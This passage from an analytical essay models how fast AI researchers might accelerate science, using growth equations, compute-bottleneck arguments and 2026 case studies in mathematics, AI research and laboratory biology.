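Faster progress could also make scientists less willing to share their ideas. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who worries that AI is using up good open problems faster than mathematicians can replace them. Tao says even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. If mathematicians respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves, both people and AI systems would have less to build on.

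## From the human pace to the pace of many AI researchers

According to Premise 4, we can use history to estimate the speed of AI research from the number of researchers and how fast they work. The crudest way is to count years of work and assume that each is worth the same, no matter who does it or when.

### Counting researcher-years

Suppose research effort has always grown by 4% a year. Then last year's effort was this year's divided by 1.04, the effort of the year before was this year's divided by 1.04², and so on. Added together, all past research effort equals only 25 years of work at today's level.

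*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a Forethought paper, puts the number of working researchers at roughly ten million. All past research would then come to about 250 million researcher-years. According to Our World in Data, official counts of researchers include master's and doctoral students who do research, and count two people who each spend half their time on research as one researcher.

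Research effort probably grew more slowly in earlier centuries, but this makes little difference. If 10,000 people had done full-time research every year for the past 2,000 years, they would have contributed 20 million researcher-years, as many as today's researchers contribute in two years.

A million AI researchers working at ten times human speed would do ten million researcher-years of work per year. That equals the work of today's human research workforce, so they would need 25 years to match all past research. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a new essay in which Amodei imagined the "country of geniuses" with 50 million members. That many AI researchers, also working at ten times human speed, would match all past research in six months.

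But AI researchers could match the hours of past research without matching its results. When two people independently make the same discovery, they do twice the work for one result, and a year of work may achieve less once the easy discoveries are gone.

### The growth equation

Economists allow for both problems with this equation:

dA/dt = θ S^λ A^φ

Here A is the stock of knowledge, S is research effort in units of today's human total, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes the returns to parallel work. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace, while at λ = 0.5 it raises the pace by only 41%. The exponent φ is positive if past discoveries make the next one easier and negative if they make it harder.

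Dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up over time gives

∫ A^(−φ) dA = θ ∫ S^λ dt

The left side depends only on the starting and ending levels of knowledge, and the right side only on the accumulated value of S^λ.

Suppose the target is whatever human researchers would have known by 2126 without AI. The human and AI paths start and end with the same knowledge, so the left side is the same for both, whatever φ is. If discoveries get much harder along the way, they get harder on both paths. AI researchers therefore reach the target once they have accumulated as much S^λ as humans would have by 2126.

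φ does matter if the target is a fixed amount of knowledge. Suppose technology now improves by 1.25% a year and research effort stays at today's level. Technology would double in about 55 years if φ is 1, 80 years if φ is 0, and 143 years if φ is −1.4, the value implied by MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures.

φ also matters if discoveries increase research effort, as when AI systems improve AI systems. If S grows in proportion to A, the equation turns into the one Ord uses, with r equal to λ + φ. Whether progress then speeds up or fizzles out depends on φ as much as on λ.

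### The last century and the next

With 4% growth, the accumulated value of S^λ is

(1 − e^(−4λ)) / 0.04λ for the last hundred years, and

(e^(4λ) − 1) / 0.04λ for the next hundred.

At λ = 1, the last century of research amounts to 24.5 years at today's level of effort. Researchers who started with the knowledge of 1926 could therefore repeat that century's progress in ten years with about 2.5 times today's effort. The next century of research amounts to 1,340 years at today's level, so completing it in ten years would take 134 times today's effort. The table also gives the figures for λ = 0.5.

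| Progress to achieve in ten years | Effort needed, λ = 1 | Effort needed, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The last century's | 2.5 times today's | 19 times today's |
| The next century's | 134 times today's | 1,020 times today's |

In both columns, the next century needs 55 times as much research effort as the last, because effort growing at 4% a year increases 55-fold in a hundred years. By the end of the next century, annual effort would be 55 times today's, and most of the century's work would come in its last few decades.

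But human research effort is unlikely to grow 55-fold, since that would mean about 550 million researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves note that the number of human researchers is ultimately limited by population growth, which is now about 1% a year and falling. If human effort grew by only 1% a year, people would discover less by 2126, and AI researchers could match them in ten years with 17 times today's effort at λ = 1, or 168 times at λ = 0.5. If human effort stopped growing altogether, AI researchers would need only 10 or 100 times today's effort, respectively. The amount of progress in "a century of progress" therefore depends heavily on how much research one thinks people would have done without AI.

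### More researchers or faster ones

λ is below 1 partly because people who work at the same time duplicate one another's work. A researcher who works twice as fast avoids this, because she knows in the afternoon what she tried in the morning. If a whole population thinks and communicates s times faster, it does in one year what it would otherwise have done in s years. With N times as many researchers at s times the speed, the pace of progress is therefore

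s × N^λ

The table shows three ways to do 100 times as much work per year.

| Researchers | Speed | Pace, λ = 1 | Pace, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as many | the same | 100 times | 10 times |
| 10 times as many | 10 times | 100 times | 32 times |
| The same number | 100 times | 100 times | 100 times |

The million AI researchers in the earlier example do better by this measure. There are a tenth as many of them as human researchers, but each works ten times as fast, so at λ = 0.5 their pace is 10 × √0.1, or 3.2 times that of today's human workforce. They would match all past research in 16 years instead of 25.

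This rule assumes that everything the researchers do speeds up. If they have to wait six weeks for cells to grow, thinking faster will not shorten the wait.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while they estimate that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year. AI contributes little at first, but once its effort matches the human total, overall effort starts to grow at nearly the AI rate. They think AI will probably reach that point within two decades, and perhaps well within one.

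MacAskill and Moorhouse get the figure of 25 by multiplying the yearly gain in how efficiently models run by the yearly growth in computing power available to run them. Developers have been using about 4.5 times as much computing power for their largest training runs each year, and better algorithms make each unit of it about three times as effective each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that developers could use these gains to cut the computing power needed to run a model of fixed ability about tenfold each year. The computing power available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year, and 10 × 2.5 is 25. They leave out gains from making each AI researcher smarter, which they expect to be large.

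If AI effort starts at today's human level and grows 25-fold a year, the growth equation gives the next century's progress in about 2.6 years at λ = 1, or 3.9 years at λ = 0.5. This assumes that labour is the only input to research. At λ = 1, the first year brings about six and a half years' worth of progress, and the second brings about 48.

The growth rate could be much lower than 25 without changing the conclusion.

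| Growth in AI effort each year | Time for the next century's progress, λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 9.9 years | 13.6 years |
| 5-fold | 4.8 years | 6.9 years |
| 10-fold | 3.5 years | 5.1 years |
| 25-fold | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case assumes that developers can no longer increase the size of training runs and that AI does not accelerate its own improvement. In this case, effort would grow fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in ten years. With λ = 0.75, they calculate that this would bring more than 300 years' worth of progress. The vast increase in effort yields only about three centuries of progress because human effort, growing at 4% a year, would itself be more than 100,000 times today's level after 300 years.

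They also calculate that making a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to rise about 600-fold. In their calculation, effort jumps about 21-fold at once and then grows by 40% a year. The 600-fold figure describes effort at the end of the decade, so it is higher than the 254-fold increase that the equation gives for constant effort at λ = 0.75.

In all these figures, the growth comes from adding researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that developers could instead give each AI researcher more time to think. If all of the 25-fold growth went into making them faster, the next century's progress at λ = 0.5 would take 2.2 years instead of 3.9, though the AI researchers would have to be about a thousand times faster by the end.

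The argument depends on AI effort continuing to grow after it reaches parity with human effort, but it depends little on when that happens. If AI effort equalled today's human effort and then stopped growing, AI would take 1,340 years at λ = 1 to produce what a growing human workforce would produce in a century.

### Amodei's compressed century and later estimates

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei estimates a similar pace without using an equation. He predicts that powerful AI would give us the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, and calls this the "compressed 21st century".

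Amodei, who used to work in biology, estimates that the field makes about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. He thinks AI could make them at least ten times as often. A few people make many of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

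Both arguments are reasonable, but the evidence for each has another possible explanation. The same few people may succeed repeatedly because early success brings them money and good students. The importance of CRISPR is also much easier to see now that we know which of the thousands of odd facts about bacteria proved useful.

A tenfold rate of discovery may also be hard to maintain. Suppose AI raises research effort enough to multiply today's pace by ten, and effort then stays constant. After ten years, the growth equation gives 40 years of progress on the human path at λ = 1, or 55 years at λ = 0.5, rather than 100, because human effort would have kept growing by 4% a year. Amodei's prediction therefore requires either that the AI workforce keep growing or that the human workforce would have stopped growing without AI.

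Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. Many discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI researchers could work on them in parallel. Other discoveries depend on earlier ones, and some experiments take time no matter how many people are available.

Predictions from 2026 vary much more widely. At a conference in Beijing in October, the Nobel-winning chemist Michael Levitt predicted that by 2056 a young scientist with AI agents might do in a year what scientists of his generation did in a lifetime. That would be roughly a thirtyfold increase in pace. The Chinese news site ifeng reports in *诺奖得主：AI将抹平科学家年龄差距* (2026) ("Nobel laureate: AI will erase the age gap between scientists") that he thought even this prediction might be too cautious.

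Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a far higher estimate in December. According to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress*, he said that a year of AI-assisted research could rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress, and that computing power and slow-moving institutions were the limits. He described teams of up to 10,000 agents working on hard problems.

The effort needed to reach Altman's upper figure depends on what a year of progress means. If it means a year at today's pace, making a thousand years of progress in one year would take 1,000 times today's effort at λ = 1, or a million times at λ = 0.5. If human effort would instead have grown by 4% a year throughout those thousand years, matching their progress in one year would take about six billion billion times today's effort even at λ = 1.

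Mathematics has recently come closest to such a pace. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results that AI systems helped produce within ten days that November, including a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It notes that landmark conjectures used to be resolved perhaps once a decade, and that people still chose the problems and suggested the initial strategies. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, but its age doesn't measure how much research the proof was worth, since most mathematicians in that time were working on something else.

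### Do AI copies count like human researchers?

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who would contribute as much. They assume that 25 times as many AI copies means 25 times as much effort, which they consider reasonable but open to disagreement.

The number of copies may grow more slowly than estimated. The evidence given for a tenfold yearly fall in the cost of running a model is that the price of a given level of performance fell from $20 per million tokens to about $0.04 in less than three years. But Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that such prices also fall because hardware gets cheaper and profit margins shrink. It estimates that software improvements alone double the efficiency of running models about every six months, which is a fourfold gain each year. Combined with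 2.5-fold yearly growth in computing power, that gives tenfold yearly growth in copies. By the table above, the next century's progress would then take 3.5 to 5.1 years, still well under a decade.

The copies' contribution is much less certain. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (*AI in Science*, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they spent most of this time on more research. In a 40-hour week, that is like adding about 18% to the scientific workforce, while parity would mean adding 100%.

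The time saved has probably not been growing 25-fold a year. At that rate, it would have grown 125-fold in the 18 months before the survey came out, so scientists would have been saving only about three minutes a week in March 2025. The survey is an imperfect test, because nobody can save more hours than they work, and because it measures how much AI helps human scientists rather than what AI researchers do by themselves. But it suggests that research effort can grow much more slowly than the number of copies.

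A count in human equivalents could also be too low. Smith argues that AI can do things that even groups of human researchers can't. No number of people who had each read a few hundred papers could replace one researcher who had read them all, so for some tasks there may be no equivalent number of humans. But for others, such as choosing which research to pursue, the results from *TASTE* suggest that a thousand copies of an AI might be worth less than one experienced person.

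### Does the human λ apply to copies?

The historical record says surprisingly little about λ, even for human researchers. When effort grows at a steady rate, the growth equation settles into a pattern in which

growth rate of knowledge = growth rate of effort × λ / (1 − φ)

The record of economic growth therefore reveals only the ratio λ / (1 − φ), which is about 0.31. A λ of 1 with a φ of −2.1 fits the record about as well as a λ of 0.75 with a φ of −1.4, or a λ of 0.5 with a φ of −0.6. If adding researchers has brought disappointing results, the cause could be duplicated work or harder problems.

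These combinations predict nearly the same steady human progress but different results from a sudden jump in effort. Achieving the next century's progress in ten years takes 134 times today's effort with the first, 254 times with the second, and 1,020 times with the third. Steady growth therefore doesn't reveal λ, which matters most once φ has dropped out. MacAskill and Moorhouse take their λ of 0.75 from Bloom and colleagues, and cite separate evidence that it is above 0.5.

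They also give a reason why λ might be higher for AI. Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of the apparent diminishing returns from adding researchers to the decline in their average ability. The millionth copy of a model is exactly as able as the first, so this part of the diminishing returns should disappear.

But the rest of the penalty could be larger for copies because they tend to have the same ideas, as Chen and colleagues' agents did when they worked on flattery. If the thousandth copy mostly repeats what the first hundred tried, λ for that problem is close to 0.

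Copies can avoid duplication more easily than human scientists because a developer can tell each copy what to work on. Human scientists often duplicate work because they compete to publish first and keep their plans secret. A million copies assigned to a million different problems would rarely duplicate one another's work, so λ may be high across science as a whole but low for any single problem.

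Developers could measure λ directly for some kinds of problem. According to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026), about 10,000 agents found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as one person would work in 440 years. But we can't calculate λ from this unless we also know how long a smaller team would have taken. If the growth equation applied to this problem, a team of 100 would have needed about a year at λ = 1, but only 37 days at λ = 0.5.

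A low λ makes less difference if the AI workforce grows very fast. With 25-fold growth, even a λ of 0.25 gives the next century's progress in about six years. But effort would have to reach hundreds of millions of times today's level, so the growth would have to continue for much longer.

### Jumps of a thousandfold

Even if economists knew λ exactly for today's number of researchers, it might change as that number grew. The growth equation describes a world where research effort rises by a few percent a year. If effort instead grew 25-fold each year, it would rise more than a thousandfold in under three years.

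Taken literally, the equation gives absurd results for very large workforces. After ten years, MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case reaches ten million times today's effort. At λ = 0.75, a workforce of that size starting from today's knowledge would complete the next century's progress in 31 hours. No number of researchers could do that if some of the discoveries had to come one after another.

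MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an alternative suggested by the economist Philip Trammell, in which researchers do the easily divided work first. As their numbers grow, they have less and less that they can usefully do in parallel. The growth rate of technology then depends on the logarithm of effort:

growth rate = θ ln(S)

They choose the units of S so that a small increase in effort has the same effect today as it would with λ = 0.75. Multiplying effort by ten million then raises the growth rate about 13-fold, from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. With the original equation, it would initially rise about 178,000-fold.

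MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear under this alternative, especially since the alternative leaves out the growing difficulty of discoveries. The case is weaker still if research effort takes the whole decade to grow ten million-fold, because technology's growth rate then reaches 19.6% a year only at the end. Technology would advance in that decade by about as much as it would in 70 years at 1.5% a year.

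With 25-fold growth in effort, a century's progress at 1.5% a year would take 8.7 years under the logarithmic rule. The original equation, with λ = 0.75, gives about three years for the next century's worth of progress. Past data can't show which estimate is closer to the truth for AI, because effective research effort in the United States took about 80 years to grow 23-fold.

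## Research steps that more researchers do not speed up

Researchers are the only part of research that the growth equation includes. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, whether ten people or ten million AI researchers work on it.

### Waiting

Let w be the share of a project's duration that no amount of thinking can shorten, and let s be how many times faster the rest of the project goes. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

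1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If a fraction w of a project's time goes to steps that can't be sped up, the whole project can't become more than 1/w times as fast, however much the other steps speed up. For example, if mice have to age for one year of a two-year project, the project will always take at least a year.

| Share spent waiting (w) | Thinking 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
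| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 0.05 | 6.9 times | 17 times | 20 times |

With w at 0.3, most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase in speed. After a second tenfold increase, about 98% of the remaining time is waiting, so a faster experiment would help far more than faster researchers.

The limit applies to a single project, or to a chain of projects in which each needs the result of the one before. A thousand laboratories could each age a group of mice at the same time and all have results at the end of the year. But a chain of ten one-year experiments takes ten years. So if the longest chain in the next century's research involves more than ten years of unavoidable waiting, no number of AI researchers can complete that research in a decade.

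### When experiments are scarce

A shortage of equipment, rather than of researchers' time, sometimes limits research. For example, testing a new way of training AI models requires computing power, and each company has a limited amount.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, analyses this problem in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, using a formula that economists apply to workers and machines. Let L be the labour that goes into AI research and K the computing power available for it, both equal to 1 today. The pace of progress is

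Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ measures how well labour and computing power can replace each other. At ρ = −1, with K fixed, this is the waiting formula with w = 0.5. At ρ = 0, the pace grows as the square root of labour and has no limit. Between these values, extra labour always helps a little but can't raise the pace above 2^(−1/ρ). Davidson's illustration uses ρ = −0.2, which gives a ceiling of 2⁵, or 32, so even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would improve AI software only about 30 times as fast as people do today.

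| ρ | Pace with 100 times the labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 10 | 32 | no limit |

Estimates from the rest of the economy mostly imply lower ceilings than 30. Davidson puts ρ between −1.2 and −0.15. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used a study of American manufacturing that estimates ρ at about −0.4, which gives a ceiling of about six. Sceptics of rapid acceleration add that people usually can't tell whether a training method works until they try it. As the easy ideas run out, each new one may also take more experiments to find.

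Davidson expects ρ to be between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. The economic studies mostly cover cases where the ratio of labour to equipment changed by a factor of about two, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Studies over longer periods find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to use the extra workers. AI experiments also need less computing power as algorithms improve. If a new algorithm is twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same computers without using weaker models.

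According to Davidson, experiments close to the size of the largest models have become rarer over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing power, yet progress has not slowed. Davidson uses this to answer the possible objection that only such experiments count. It is good evidence against a strict bottleneck, though the number of researchers also grew over that decade and may have made up for the shortage of large experiments.

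Experiments on small models could still miss some important methods that barely help small models but help large ones a great deal. Davidson (2026) accepts in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this makes acceleration less likely. He expects the effect to be small, but that expectation depends on his guess about how AI companies measure their progress.

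The ceiling of 30 depends on ρ and on the formula giving labour and computing power equal weight at the starting point, whatever that point is. One commenter on Davidson's original post imagined a world with today's computers but only one AI researcher, a slow thinker called Bob. Applied to that world, the same formula would imply that billions of superintelligences would make progress only a few times faster than Bob, which is absurd, because today's researchers already do much better than that.

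The ceiling depends heavily on the weights. Suppose ρ is −0.2, and 1% more computing power would now raise the pace by 0.8%, while 1% more labour would raise it by 0.2%. The ceiling is then about 3. If the two percentages are swapped, it is about 3,100. Davidson's figure therefore shows how a ceiling could arise but is a poor basis for a forecast. He is uncertain himself, and gives a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone will achieve the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training computation within a year.

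### Can better reasoning replace experiments?

AIs doing research might avoid much of the waiting by learning more from each experiment. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, accepts that fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results, but says they could use the time to design better tests, or run many tests together and separate the results afterwards. People already try to learn more from each experiment when experiments are expensive. For example, engineers fit as many instruments as they can onto a space probe because they can't easily send another.

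Better planning could reduce w, the share of a project's time spent waiting. If it removed two-thirds of the waiting from a project with w at 0.3, the maximum speedup from faster thinking would rise from 3.3 times to 10 times.

The page's main example is general relativity. Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington organised expeditions to photograph the stars around the Sun during the total eclipse of May 1919, and found that the Sun's gravity bent their light as Einstein had predicted. According to the page, the eight-year wait for this test did not hold up science, because careful thinkers could already tell that the theory was right from its explanation of the drift in Mercury's orbit.

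Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915, so the wait for the 1919 eclipse test was less than four years. It was eight years only if we count from 1911, when he first calculated how much starlight should bend near the Sun. But that calculation gave half the correct amount. German astronomers went to Crimea to test it at the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians detained them. A good measurement would have shown that Einstein's figure was wrong. He later corrected it by reasoning alone, which supports the page's argument, but he had believed the wrong figure for four years.

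General relativity was also unusually easy to check against old data. Astronomers had already measured the drift in Mercury's orbit precisely, and the theory had no adjustable number that Einstein could have tuned to match it. Kepler had a similar advantage, because Brahe had already made the observations Kepler needed.

Many discoveries depend on new experiments. Naval doctors had decades of experience treating scurvy with citrus fruit and still misunderstood why it worked. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 but couldn't calculate its mass, and it took a giant particle collider to find it in 2012. Many physicists also expected the collider to find evidence of supersymmetry, partly because the theory was so elegant, but so far it has found none. In medicine, most drugs that enter human trials fail, although each one looked promising enough to justify the cost. Better reasoning would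 probably prevent some of these failures, but existing data often fit several explanations, and researchers then need an experiment to tell which is right.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians rarely have to wait for experiments, so w is close to zero. In 2026, AI systems made some of their most impressive discoveries in mathematics. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours did about 100 agent-years of work, counting a year as 365 24-hour days. This is an upper estimate, because OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that its researchers moved agents over from other problems during the run.

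The agents first solved a similar problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. That took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, or a little over half an agent-year. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's researchers had separate groups try different approaches, then used another AI system to collect the most useful ideas and share them between groups. The students in Derex and Boyd's partly connected groups also worked apart before they exchanged results.

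According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had been developing since at least 2021. The two mathematicians combined infinitely many layers, each well behaved by itself, into a flow that reaches infinite speed. But combining the layers also made the outside force on the fluid too irregular to meet the terms of the Millennium Prize, and the agents found a way to keep the force smooth.

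OpenAI's proofs may also have drawn on unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used AI to solve related problems. Buckmaster alleges, according to Scientific American, that word of their method reached OpenAI before they could publish, and that OpenAI then used it to complete its proofs. OpenAI says that a rumour prompted its effort, but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs, but its Euler proof was very different.

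This dispute matters a great deal for who deserves the credit, but less for premise 4. Even if OpenAI is right about everything, the 88 hours cover only the last stage of a project that people had nearly finished. A rumour that someone has solved a problem is also useful, because it suggests the problem is worth a large effort.

Other major results soon followed. In October an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in "The Exponential Time Refutation". In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force, which Terence Tao discussed on his blog. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came the same month. These results are evidence that Navier–Stokes was not just a lucky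 case that people had almost solved. We can't use them to work out how the pace depends on the number of agents, because the models were also improving.

### AI research

AI research is a mixed case, because its experiments run on computers but can be slow and expensive. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives data on how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. The measure, called log-perplexity or loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss means better predictions.

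*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses these data for METR, covering 13 models tested on code from OpenAI that the models had not seen in training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before that date and by about 17% a year after it.

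AI researchers may have caused some of this acceleration, but there are other explanations. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it fixed the problem, two years of ordinary human research and unused computing power would have produced gains all at once. Raschka notes that the chart doesn't show how much computing power each model took to train.

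Better data could also have contributed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using methods and data from different years. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss, and that the company admits its test set is small. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was much more capable. This is because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out alongside Anthropic's own figures. A sevenfold change in the slope therefore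 does not mean that the pace of AI research changed sevenfold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers more direct evidence, drawn from Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) says that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and that METR guessed AI caused most of the increase. The computing power used for training had not started growing any faster. Davidson takes this as evidence against the most extreme bottlenecks, but not against a ceiling at several times today's pace.

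In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may instead have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year or so earlier. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI agents with that because they were not yet good enough. Even if AI researchers caused the whole increase, a doubling doesn't show whether the ceiling is 6, 30 or higher.

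### Laboratory science

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reported that about 950 Claude agents had found a group of enzymes encoded in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The enzymes are accompanied by repeated stretches of DNA, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR. Anthropic had formed the research group that spring, so the agents found the pattern within a few months.

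Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the finding is disputed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), a biologist in Copenhagen says his team had already been studying the same enzymes for four years. If he is right, the agents caught up with part of the frontier of human knowledge but may not have extended it.

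Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do, and human scientists do all the laboratory work at Anthropic. AI researchers might have recognised the importance of CRISPR much sooner than people did, but they would still have needed experiments to show that it could edit genes.

AI can make some biological research much faster without speeding up the slowest steps. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how Claude, in under four weeks of work, made more than 30 programs for predicting and designing biological molecules run about four times as fast. This supports Davidson's point that researchers can run more experiments on the same computers. But if running such programs takes up 10% of a drug project's time, making them four times as fast speeds up the whole project by only about 8%.

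The survey by Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT suggests that many scientists already have this problem. AI was saving them time, but 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, as Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41%. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may overrepresent frequent users of AI.

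Scientists also have to check what AI gives them. Among those who saved time, nearly half spent more than a quarter of the time they saved on checking. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) explains that in laboratory science, checking a result often means doing the experiment. A mathematician can run a proof through Lean, but a biologist checking a protein's predicted function has to make the protein and test it. Robots can do some chemistry experiments, but the Stanford scientist James Zou, quoted by Hall, says experiments on animals are much harder to automate.

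A growing backlog helps only if researchers can tell which ideas are best. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month, and one in ten is right. If AI doubles the supply to 20 a month, the laboratory will still make one discovery a month on average by choosing at random, but would make two if it could always pick out the right ones. Codreanu told Gamble that AI might help scientists choose, but the *TASTE* results suggest that models are not yet good at this. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for organisations that fund science.

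### What history measured

These cases expose a problem with premise 4. In the past, the number of researchers grew along with the number of laboratories, telescopes and computers. Bloom and colleagues estimated research effort from total research spending, which includes equipment, so their figures describe what happens when researchers and equipment increase together. If AI researchers multiply 25-fold a year and laboratories don't, progress in laboratory science will probably be slower than those figures suggest.

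Mathematics is closer to what the growth equation describes, but successes there can make progress look faster than it is. Companies announce the problems their systems solve and say much less about the rest. OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes project is more informative than most. The agents tried all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, producing about 300 billion tokens, of which about 130 billion went into solving Navier–Stokes. OpenAI announced no solutions to other Millennium Prize problems at the time from the remaining 170 billion, though its researchers had moved agents away from those problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising.

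Choosing the problem in advance gives a fairer test. Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist, publicly challenged AI companies to carry out an extremely long calculation in particle physics that he expected to be too hard. He chose a calculation because nobody can tell how hard a new mathematical idea is to find until someone finds it. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) reports that Claude did the calculation within about a month. The result is strong, but it covers only one problem, and Anthropic would have been less likely to publish his article if Claude had failed.

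The supply of open problems can also limit the pace of research. Suppose a field has 1,000 of them, and a new AI system can solve 300 within a year. If mathematicians pose 50 new problems a year and the system can solve the same share of those, it will solve only 15 a year after that. Treating the first year as the normal pace would overestimate later progress by a factor of 20. A better system would bring another burst, and AI systems might also pose good problems. But the results of late 2026 drew on problems that people had been collecting for more than a century, so they can't show how fast AI researchers would progress once they had used those problems up.
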